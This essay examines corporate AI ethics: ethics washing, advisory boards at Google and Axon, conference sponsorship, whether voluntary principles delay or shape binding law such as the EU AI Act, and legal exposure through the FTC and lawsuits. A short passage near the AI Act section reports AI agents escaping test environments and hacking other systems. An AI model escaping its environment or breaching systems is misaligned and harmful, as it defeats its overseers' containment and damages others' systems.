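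Phan and colleagues think companies welcome ethical work only until it threatens their business. Their example is Timnit Gebru, who lost her job on Google's ethics team in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru was an employee, though, and a professor with a permanent post risks much less by offending a sponsor. Phan and colleagues also acknowledge that industry money has paid for a great deal of good, independent scholarship. Their own book began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from a learned society funded mainly by government grants and members' subscriptions. They valued the grant most for its prestige, which allowed them to ask other people to donate their time, so funding evidently brings credibility even when no company is involved.

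Steinhoff (2023) offers a bolder theory in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*. He argues that large firms not only improve their reputations through outside ethics research but also indirectly set its agenda and then use the results in their own business. He adds that companies can never reconcile ethics with profit, because any firm that spends money on other ends loses out to its competitors. That seems too strong, since bad behaviour can also cost a firm money if customers, courts or employees make it pay. Steinhoff calls his paper theoretical and uses his interviews mainly as background.

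### The people who "own" ethics

Outside criticism reaches product teams through particular employees. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at established technology companies, most of whom had some formal responsibility for ethics. In corporate jargon they "owned" ethics, meaning they had to get other departments to attend to it. Nearly all of them said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. One had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out unsuitable business customers.

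Metcalf and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that people inside these companies wanted to do good, ethical work. But the ethics owners relied on colleagues they could not compel to cooperate. A senior research leader said that if an ethics process is a "massive roadblock" that adds no value, people "literally won't do it". Another interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the ethics owners' collective goal "is not to stop the technology industry".

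This gives some support to the presumption claim, since people whose influence depends on being useful to product teams will seldom propose not building a product. However, seventeen people is a small sample, and companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues point out. Refusals may therefore be more common than the public can tell.

Secrecy about advice also helps explain how consulting people who have no power can confer approval. If a company announces that it consulted respected experts about a product but keeps their advice confidential, customers never learn if the experts advised against it. Greene and colleagues noticed the same thing in early AI principles, under their theme of stakeholder-driven legitimacy. An adviser without a veto can still keep her involvement from being taken as approval if she is free to tell the public what she recommended.

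### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, wrote that the council would consider hard questions, such as face recognition, arising under the AI principles Google had published the previous June. It would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The members included Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher who defined "ethics shopping"; Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

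Acquisti left within days, saying he did not believe this was "the right forum" for him (Android Authority, *Google's week-old AI ethics group is already a hot mess*). On 1 April a group of Google employees called for James's removal in an open letter that described her views as "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition against her (MIT Technology Review, *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*). On 4 April Google closed the council, which had never met, saying it could not "function as we wanted".

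Bryson (2019), a member of Google's advisory council, defended it in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. She wrote that Google had wanted the council to spend a whole day testing the company's proposed policy on face recognition, and she thought the members would have done this well. She rejected the description "ethics board" and said that no one had ever meant the council to have executive control of Google. In her view, its value lay in bringing together people whom Google would never employ.

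Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, criticise Google's council for the same arrangements. Its members were unpaid, would have met only four times a year and could only make recommendations, which Google's engineers were free to ignore. Biddle and colleagues propose that an ethics office has power, rather than being merely symbolic, if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, would be hard to replace, and is central enough that abolishing it would disrupt other departments. Google abolished its council with no visible disruption. According to The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019), an ethics board with real power remained in place at the company.

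Bryson and her critics can both be right, since a consultant may be useful without being able to make anyone follow the advice. The problem was that Walker introduced Google's council as a complement to the governance structure that put the company's principles into practice, and readers could easily have taken that to mean the council provided oversight.

The episode became a standard example of ethics washing, but it is poor evidence of Google's motives. The council closed before it had given any advice for Google to ignore. Google may have chosen James to please conservatives in Washington or, as Bryson believes, because it wanted outspoken people with a wide range of views. The episode is clearer evidence that borrowing credibility can go wrong, since Google's own staff were part of the audience and one appointment turned many of them against the whole council.

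Several experts told MIT Technology Review what a better council would need. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted one with "authority to say no to projects". Metcalf said companies are comfortable with the daily work of reducing a product's harms but "terrified" of judging that a product line "should be spiked".

### Axon's board and the drones

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up its ethics board in April 2018. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) states that the board's purpose is to give advice, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon picked the first members. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice campaigners it approached declined to join, and an open letter criticised the board's composition and working principles. The eleven members serving in 2019 were each entitled to $5,000 a year, plus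 $5,000 for each of two full meetings. They had signed confidentiality agreements covering products still in development, but they could discuss a technology publicly once Axon had disclosed it.

They used that freedom in their report, which concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras and asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. But Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, quoted in Complex, promised only that the company would not be "commercializing" face matching on its body cameras "at this time". Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* reported that Axon would continue its research, including on ways to remove bias from the algorithms.

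Axon's advisory board had no veto, but it obtained a public limit on what the company would sell. How much difference the board made depends on what Axon would have done without it. Smith also cited technical limitations, so the company may have given up little.

The board objected mainly to errors and to unequal performance across races and genders, which better engineering might fix. Its members had begun to discuss whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be justified, a question that UNESCO's questionnaire puts first, but they put off the rest of that discussion until the technology met their conditions.

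In the spring of 2022 most of the board's members voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Smith then announced, despite the board's vote, that Axon would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Within days nine board members had resigned and Axon had paused the project.

The resignations show that advisers can bargain with the credibility they lend a company. The members could not forbid the drones, but they could publicly withdraw their support. That threat probably works best before anyone carries it out. After the members left, Axon no longer had to answer to the people who had obtained the 2019 promise and knew most about it.

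In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the board, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny. The trial does not prove that Smith was insincere in 2019, since he had said "at this time" and the technology had six years to improve. But anyone who concluded from the 2019 headlines that Axon had renounced face recognition was mistaken, because the company never promised to do so.

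### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Access Now, which helped to prepare the Toronto Declaration, made a similar decision in October 2020, when it resigned from the Partnership on AI. It complained that civil society groups had a shrinking role there. It had also seen no sign that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or got them to consult such groups systematically. By then Access Now was campaigning to ban face recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance, and some of the Partnership's members had developed them.

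This is the testimony of one disappointed member, and others stayed. It also concerns influence over the companies more than their motives for joining. A company could join such a body in good faith, attend the meetings, and still make its product decisions elsewhere. The effect on a campaigning group may be much the same as if the company had joined in bad faith, because the group's name on the list of partners suggests that it has a say in what the companies do.

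### Sponsors at the fairness conference

The main academic meeting on these subjects is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). It grew out of the FATML community, whose principles Greene and colleagues studied. Phan and colleagues report that the conference relies on subsidies from large technology companies, and that academics go there to meet future collaborators and employers. According to Parviainen, a $75,000 sponsorship in 2023 included thanks from the stage in the opening and closing remarks and a logo at the venue.

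Evidence that the money shapes the research is weaker. Phan and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft warned of "corporate capture" at FAccT. The paper's main example was an audit of hiring software made by pymetrics. The conference had accepted the audit for publication although pymetrics had paid for it and some pymetrics employees had co-written it. That is a plain conflict of interest, but it does not show that the audit's findings were wrong.

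Young, Katell and Krafft presented their criticism at FAccT itself, in a year when others there also attacked the conference's values and organisation, so sponsors evidently had not silenced it. Phan and colleagues could reply that a reputation for open criticism makes a conference more attractive to sponsors. But that reply makes their theory hard to test, because suppressing criticism and publishing it would both support it. A fairer test would compare researchers who take company money with similar researchers who don't, and count how often each group recommends that a system should not exist.

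### Competing for scientists

Academics can also influence companies by going to work for them. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, argue that AI scientists tend to favour responsible AI, and that firms publish principles partly to attract them. These scientists were scarce enough to be selective about where they worked. Ahmed and Jia quote Palantir's chief executive as saying that some of his favourite employees had left over the company's work for the US immigration authorities.

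Ahmed and Jia had research assistants search the web for principles published by 8,734 firms active in AI, and found them at only 125 (about 1.4%). They then compared firms' principles with their job advertisements, research papers and patents. Each one-unit rise in a logarithmic measure of advertisements for AI scientists with doctorates was associated with 22% higher odds that a firm had principles. The result was similar for specialists in deep learning, where AI talent was scarcest, but there was no clear relationship for other AI scientists. Firms that wrote more papers with university researchers were also more likely to have principles, but firms with more AI patents were not.

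This pattern fits the idea that scientists with bargaining power push firms towards principles, but the results are correlations and fall well short of proof. The main regressions use only 496 observations because most of the 8,734 firms in the search lacked the necessary financial data. Ahmed and Jia acknowledge that doing AI research might itself alert a firm to the dangers, although demand for deep learning scientists mattered more when they included both in one model. In several other models, demand for scientists outside AI also predicted principles, which fits poorly with an explanation that depends on what AI scientists in particular believe. The study also measures only whether a firm published principles.

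If Ahmed and Jia are right, the claim that firms are insincere needs qualifying. A firm that adopts principles to attract staff acts out of self-interest, but it may still intend to follow them, since employees who chose it for its principles are well placed to notice when it breaks them. How long that incentive lasts depends on the job market. Ahmed and Jia mention that many firms cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs, when employees generally have less power to object. Scientists' preferences also give other people only limited protection. An engineer who dislikes what her employer is building can take another job, but a person on a police watch list has no comparable way to withdraw.

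## Do voluntary principles hold off binding law or prepare the way for it?

A person on a police watch list depends on the law to limit what officers may do with her photograph. According to the delay claim, voluntary principles make her wait longer for that law or leave her with a weaker one. These two harms need separate evidence, because a legislature can pass a statute promptly and still leave out the most important prohibitions.

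### Ethics in place of law

In 2018 Wagner complained that ethics was becoming an escape from regulation, and he blamed officials as well as companies. Almost everyone in technology policy agreed that something had to be done, but few could say what, and ethics was an easy option. The European Commission had threatened to regulate AI more strictly without explaining what would make it act or what the law would contain. Wagner thought it could have been more specific, since the EU had been much firmer about personal data in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

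Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. In The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Ochigame accused companies of promoting ethical AI as a lobbying strategy. Ochigame argued that the industry tends to support voluntary principles, as well as mild laws requiring technical adjustments that barely affect profits, and to oppose laws that restrict or ban a technology. Some large firms may prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford compliance teams more easily than their smaller rivals.

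Face recognition fits this account well. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned their own departments from using it. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for less restrictive laws that would require technical measures such as tests for bias. Washington passed a law of this kind in March 2020.

Ochigame also described a dispute inside the Partnership on AI, the industry-founded body that Access Now later left. California had passed a bill to replace cash bail with algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, and in late 2018 the Partnership drafted advice on how to use them. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such tools altogether. One colleague warned that the draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. Joichi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, told a hedge fund manager that the Partnership's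 members "water down stuff we try to say".

These messages are good evidence that the Partnership softened its advice, but not that the advice affected the law. California voters rejected the bail reform in November 2020, so it never took effect. None of the Partnership's major companies sold these tools. Ochigame thinks this made it easier for the companies to concede that nobody should be detained on a score alone, but it also means that sales cannot explain why the companies defended the tools. They may have wanted to protect the general idea that technical fixes are enough, although the messages do not show this.

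The German software company SAP stated a motive most clearly. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, quotes a SAP report that recommended a global code of conduct as "a market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation". In 2018 SAP also cautioned European policymakers against rushing into AI legislation. By 2021 its position was unusual. De Laat searched the publications of 24 AI companies that had committed to principles and found that ten had taken a position on government regulation. Nearly all of the ten accepted that some was necessary. In January 2018 Microsoft wanted more time to identify the right principles before anyone wrote new laws, but by July it was asking Congress to regulate face recognition.

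De Laat concludes that company principles neither delayed nor softened regulation. The claim about delay is plausible, because public pressure soon forced the largest companies to accept that legislation was coming. But the claim about softening does not follow, because De Laat also reports that these companies mostly wanted rules for high-risk uses, as a middle course between no regulation and outright bans. Ochigame expected them to support mild law of this kind.

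### The expert group's red lines

SAP was also represented in the High-Level Expert Group that the Commission asked to write its own guidelines. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count only four ethics experts in the group. They write that SAP was represented three times, through an employee, through the lobby group Digitaleurope, and through the expert group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

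Thomas Metzinger, one of the ethicists, had the job of proposing "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. He worked with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. The group's published version described "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

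The change matters because weighing can justify almost anything if the expected benefit is large enough. In slides for a European Parliament event in March, Metzinger (2019) warned that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more", although some situations might offer no ethically acceptable trade-off. After the guidelines appeared in April, he called them a case of ethical whitewashing in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. In extracts printed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls them "a compromise of which I am not proud", but still the best in the world on the subject. According to Times Higher Education, he later told university leaders that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation.

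Metzinger had lost the dispute he was describing, but others support his account. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, had made sure the term was removed. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on some unsuccessful drafts, shared his disappointment.

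Academics as well as industry were responsible for deletions. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as machines that become conscious or escape human control. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and it shrank to a footnote.

Klöver and Fanta also found that the group had postponed its other task, recommending how the EU should regulate AI. It suspended that discussion in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines on time, and had not resumed it by April 2019. But the group delivered its recommendations that June, when the Commission wanted them, so the pause probably shortened the group's debate more than it delayed legislation. The recommendations called for a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale, which had been on Metzinger's list.

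### From guidelines to the AI Act

In July 2019, three months after the guidelines came out, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president. Instead, she produced a White Paper in February 2020, which disappointed many members of the expert group, according to two of the group's ethicists in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Legislators took a little over three years to adopt the proposal, about a year less than they took over the GDPR. Any delay from the guidelines must therefore have come before April 2021, and was probably no more than a year or two.

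The Act's preamble lists all seven of the expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI. Several became legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to sort job applicants. Providers must make these systems accurate, robust and secure, examine their data for bias, keep records, give customers adequate information and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act does least to make societal and environmental well-being a legal duty. It leaves that requirement largely to voluntary codes of conduct, for which it suggests the 2019 guidelines as a source.

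The red lines had a more mixed fate:

| Red line on Metzinger and Bergmann's list | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Banned where the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Police may not do this live in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack; searching recorded footage is high-risk but lawful |
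| AI systems that operate in disguise | Lawful, but providers must let people know they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |

So softening the guidelines did not keep bans out of the law. The Act also prohibits practices beyond these four, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the untargeted scraping of face photographs from the internet. The European Parliament added both bans during the negotiations, after campaigners pressed for them. The guidelines seem to have contributed most to the Act's duties, while the bans owed more to ordinary politics.

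Turning principles into duties can also carry their assumptions into law. De Laat notes that five of the expert group's seven requirements match the core of what the companies had already promised. A city that ranks benefit claimants by their likelihood of fraud would probably be using a high-risk system under the Act. It would have to supervise the ranking properly and assess its effect on people's rights, but neither duty would require it to show that it needs a ranking. A statute can therefore disprove the claim that principles postpone law without disproving the claim that they entrench the assumption that automation should be improved rather than refused. Dignum, who had helped to write the guidelines, has a related objection. *AI Policy for Whom?*, which she wrote with Ericson, Carli and colleagues, criticises the Act for putting economic growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective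 welfare.

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The duties for high-risk systems were originally due on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Its main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It did not argue that companies were already regulating themselves, so voluntary principles do not explain this delay.

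The Commission may soon use its new powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

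### Does self-regulation reduce the demand for law?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told some people about a voluntary scheme and tested whether they still wanted a law. They studied three groups that demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials.

Malhotra described the method to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019). The researchers first asked people whether they supported strict regulations, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Then they described how companies might regulate themselves by using plastic containers with recycled content, which would be 70% in a demanding version and 30% in a weak one. The researchers also varied whether all or only half of the industry's companies took part. Finally, they asked again about the strict regulation.

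Fairly modest voluntary schemes reduced support for strict government rules in all three groups. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how ambitious the scheme was, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. An industry might therefore reduce support for strict rules more with an easy promise from every company than with a demanding promise from half of them.

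This supports the delay claim, but applying it to AI takes care. A promise of 30% recycled content is specific and easy to check, while most AI principles are neither. Participation is also low across the industry, as Ahmed and Jia found. But a legislator may care only about the few companies that build the most powerful models, and nearly all of those have published something.

Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed 1,564 people in Switzerland shortly before a referendum on how Swiss firms behave abroad. About 60% initially favoured state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. If the same is true of AI, a framework that everyone dismisses as ethics washing would do little to hold off a law, and companies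 that keep their promises would be more likely to delay one, as did the city whose good example persuaded legislators to shelve their bill.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found the opposite effect. When companies announced that they were adopting a practice such as selling eggs from cage-free hens, public support for a law requiring it could rise, although the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation that Dana and Nadler considered is that the announcement alerts people to a problem that needs regulating.

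The two results may be compatible, because the studies asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about a law that would require every company to do what some were already doing. Malhotra and colleagues asked about a law that went well beyond what the companies had offered. Voluntary action could make it easier to enact a law requiring the same action and harder to enact a stricter one. If this applies to AI, company principles would prepare the way for compulsory bias testing and hold off a ban. The history of the AI Act is only partly consistent with that, since the EU did enact several bans.

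Surveys about AI itself offer mixed support for the idea that trust in companies lowers the demand for law. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of strong regulation, but the association disappeared once the researchers controlled for how risky people thought AI was. Trust may therefore reduce support for regulation by making AI seem less dangerous. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Its respondents preferred government authority to private authority on average, although Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation. If ethics frameworks were meant to persuade the public that companies could govern AI alone, they have mostly failed.

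Even if self-regulation delays a law, the public may not be worse off. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* uses a formal model to show that the possibility of self-regulation causes delays but also saves administrative costs. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm people suffer during the delay, and a person on a watch list would weigh that harm differently from an official who saves the money.

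### When a promise becomes legally usable

A published principle can also support a case under existing law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company intended this. IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability* applies this to the safety commitments that seven companies made at the White House in 2023. The FTC and state authorities can enforce such commitments, even though they look non-binding, because they are representations in commerce.

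When a company breaks a public promise, a first offence often leads only to an order governing its conduct, and large penalties come later, if the company breaks that order. Facebook, for example, told users that they could keep their information private and then, according to the FTC, repeatedly allowed others to see it. The company settled in 2012 and accepted an order governing its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly breaking that order.

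Deception law works best on specific promises. A regulator could check "we will not sell this to police forces" against a company's sales records, but would struggle to prove that a product failed to be "socially beneficial". Axon's promise not to commercialise face matching on its body cameras "at this time" would give a regulator very little to enforce. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a company to keep its principles vague, which makes them less useful to everyone else. A company can also sell a harmful product and comply fully with deception law, as long as it tells the truth about the product.

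In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law, but it shows that a regulator can investigate companies' safeguards without a new AI statute.

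Other plaintiffs are citing company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, alleging violations of California's laws against unfair business practices. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Because the leaders gave warnings rather than promises, the companies have not broken a promise merely by continuing to build. But the warnings may help show that the companies knew of a risk. Early AI principles seldom mentioned non-development, which these plaintiffs are asking for.

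On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

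Whatever the court decides, the suit shows that executives can incur legal costs by speaking in favour of restraint. Antitrust law lets a company slow down alone, but rivals that agree to slow down together risk liability. Yet a company that fears losing customers may be willing to stop only if its rivals stop too. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without an exemption or clear guidance, companies have a reason to prefer separate, cautiously worded principles to a joint commitment not to build something.

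### Telling delay from preparation

Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, accept that companies often use ethics boards to prevent or narrow legislation. But they argue that ethics and law need not compete, and they want ethics to be the law's "critical best friend". Even after parliament has passed a statute, on their view, people still have to ask how they should live, and the answers may give them reasons to change the law.

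UK healthcare is one model for how voluntary principles and binding law can interact, because professional ethics and law have long influenced each other there. Quebec's Bill 29 is a proposal to bring computing into the regulated profession of engineering, with licences. Licensing could make a practical difference, because an employee who ignores her company's AI principles answers only to the company, which may approve of what she did, while a licensed engineer who breaks her profession's code can lose the right to practise.

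Delacroix and Wagner also describe how principles can prepare badly for binding law. The expert group's draft guidelines started from the EU's fundamental rights and turned them into principles such as "do good" and "do no harm". No one could recover the legal meaning of freedom of expression from either phrase. If legislators had worked only from the principles, they could have passed a law quickly and still lost some of the rights people already had.

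Differences between countries are weak evidence that voluntary principles delay binding law. The United States and the United Kingdom produced a large share of the early AI principles, and neither had a general AI statute when the EU passed its own, which fits the delay claim. But Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so its inaction on AI may have nothing to do with ethics principles. A better test would be whether, within one legislature, bills moved more slowly for the uses of AI that industry principles covered than for other uses.

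Lobbying records could provide more direct evidence. Researchers could collect companies' submissions on a single bill and note whether each company cites its principles as a reason to reject the bill, as SAP did with its proposed code, or as a model for the bill's clauses. They could then compare successive drafts to see whose requests succeeded. The same bill could easily show both effects. If a ban disappeared after companies pointed to their voluntary safeguards, that would be evidence that principles weaken law, while a vague principle that became an enforceable duty, with a regulator to supervise it, would be evidence that they prepare the way for it.

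To separate the effects on public opinion, researchers could adapt the design Malhotra and colleagues used and show people a vague set of AI principles, a specific promise with outside checks, or nothing. They would then ask each group about a law requiring police forces to test face recognition for bias and a law banning police from using it. If principles both prepare the way for mild laws and hold off strict ones, people who read the specific promise should support compulsory testing more, and the ban less, than people who read nothing.

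## Is the fault in ethics itself or in how organisations use it?

A company that cites its principles to head off a ban may be misusing something worthwhile. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that AI principles are largely worthless to begin with. If he is right, critics should stop writing principles and try something else. If the fault instead lies with companies, someone independent might be able to use the same principles to justify refusing a system.

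### Are principles useless?

Munn, a media scholar, calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He says they are meaningless because people agree on the words without agreeing on what they require. The Montreal Declaration asks AI developers to promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", but a system that helps people do business also uses energy and so may harm other creatures. Free traders and environmentalists both favour sustainability, which the oil and gas industry also invokes to promote AI. A company can therefore define its existing principles to suit a product it has already planned, without having to look for more convenient ones.

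By "isolated" Munn means that engineers learn little ethics at university and then join an industry with a record of sexism and racism, which a code about a single product cannot correct. He calls AI development "a-ethical" rather than unethical, because ethical dilemmas never occur to the developers. This fits badly with the insincerity claim, since someone who has never thought about a principle is not secretly planning to break it. The complaint about toothlessness is that nobody is penalised for breaking a principle, but that is a fault in the institutions around the principle, as it is when a statute goes unenforced.

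Munn's boldest claim is that principles are dangerous as well as useless, because in a "zero-sum world" they take money and expertise from better projects. He gives no figures. The claim is plausible for academics, who cannot audit a system while they are drafting guidelines, but less so for company money, since a firm that closed its ethics office would probably not give the savings to a regulator.

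Munn would rather see work on "AI justice", which means examining systems of oppression and consulting the people AI affects, along with narrower work on accuracy, documentation and audits, backed by fines or bans. But one of the auditing schemes he recommends lets developers check how well their work matches their organisation's principles, so it still depends on principles. He also cites a dataset of faces balanced by gender and skin type. Hassein, who opposed making face recognition work better on Black people, would call that improving a system the police should not have. Munn does include halting a service among the possible remedies.

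*In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) argues that Munn's criticism is mostly unfair and that various guidelines already contain what he proposes. This is plausible for justice, which is one of the most common principles in the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. Munn could answer that a guideline recommending audits does not make anyone carry them out.

In *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, Elizabeth Seger (2022) makes a different defence. She argues that principles help to maintain values and habits within a profession, which make its members readier to follow binding rules. She thinks principles soon run into trouble in their usual role, as a starting point from which engineers work out specific rules. She wants them to supplement outside regulation, not to replace it. Her argument is plausible, because no inspector can watch every engineer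 and a rule about personal data works better among people who already care about privacy. But if Munn is right about the industry, the habits Seger hopes to maintain have not yet formed.

Munn has since softened his position. In the interview *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (Hendrix, 2022), he said that a professional code for computing was "good as a starting point", as long as the profession agreed on what terms such as transparency meant for its own work. He accepts the role that Seger largely gives up, and "useless" seems to overstate his view.

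### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Bietti thinks many critics have moved from attacking companies' misuse of ethics to attacking moral reasoning itself, which she calls "ethics bashing". The human rights expert Philip Alston joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Paul Nemitz, a defender of binding law, asked which AI problems society could safely leave to ethics and which needed enforceable rules. Bietti objects that people make moral judgements whenever they write, interpret or apply a law, so law cannot be an alternative to ethics. She makes a similar objection to critics who prefer "justice" to ethics, since justice is a moral idea.

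The longer version of Bietti's argument appeared in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal issue edited by Green. There she argues that ethics has instrumental value when it brings about something else, such as a better policy or reputation, and intrinsic value when the inquiry is worth pursuing for itself, because people who pursue it honestly come to understand a question better. The same inquiry can have both. She accuses both ethics washers and ethics bashers of seeing ethics only as a means to an end.

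Her example of surveillance shows how moral reasoning can help people choose between improving a technology and refusing it. Some people object to surveillance because those who feel watched censor themselves and develop less freely. They might accept forms that open up worthwhile opportunities, such as suitable jobs. Others object to the harm it causes, and will want to reduce discrimination. Still others think covert or unequal surveillance fails to respect people as equals, and may want to ban it. The resident who objects to being ranked by her likelihood of fraud, however fairly, probably has this last kind of reason. If she refuses to discuss ethics, she cannot explain why a better ranking would not satisfy her.

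Bietti considers most corporate ethics a façade. She points out that Apple has barred its resident philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances. She also describes Facebook's Oversight Board, whose outside experts rule on disputed posts. Even if the board judges the posts fairly, it may draw attention away from the algorithms that decide what users see, leaving Facebook free to keep developing them as it pleases.

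She seems to go too far when she says that the more people engage in ethics for outside rewards, the less moral value it has for society. If an ethics panel saves a claimant from a false accusation, the claimant benefits just as much even if the panel's members came only for the fee. Their motives matter more when the right decision would cost them the fee.

Munn and Bietti disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Munn uses "ethics" in the dictionary sense of a set of moral principles, while Bietti is defending the activity of moral reasoning. Lists of principles could be useless even if moral reasoning is indispensable.

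### Who decides what counts as ethics?

Green thinks the parties are really fighting over this ambiguity. He calls tech ethics "a terrain of contestation", meaning that everyone claims to want ethical technology but disagrees about what that requires and who has the authority to say. People use the word "ethics" for moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance, so a company lawyer and an activist can both call for more ethics and want contradictory things.

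Green sees a resemblance between the European expert group that dropped its red lines and the Asilomar conference of the 1970s. Biologists organised the conference when they feared that the public would demand a say in genetic engineering. The organisers left biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the scientists then treated what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could judge.

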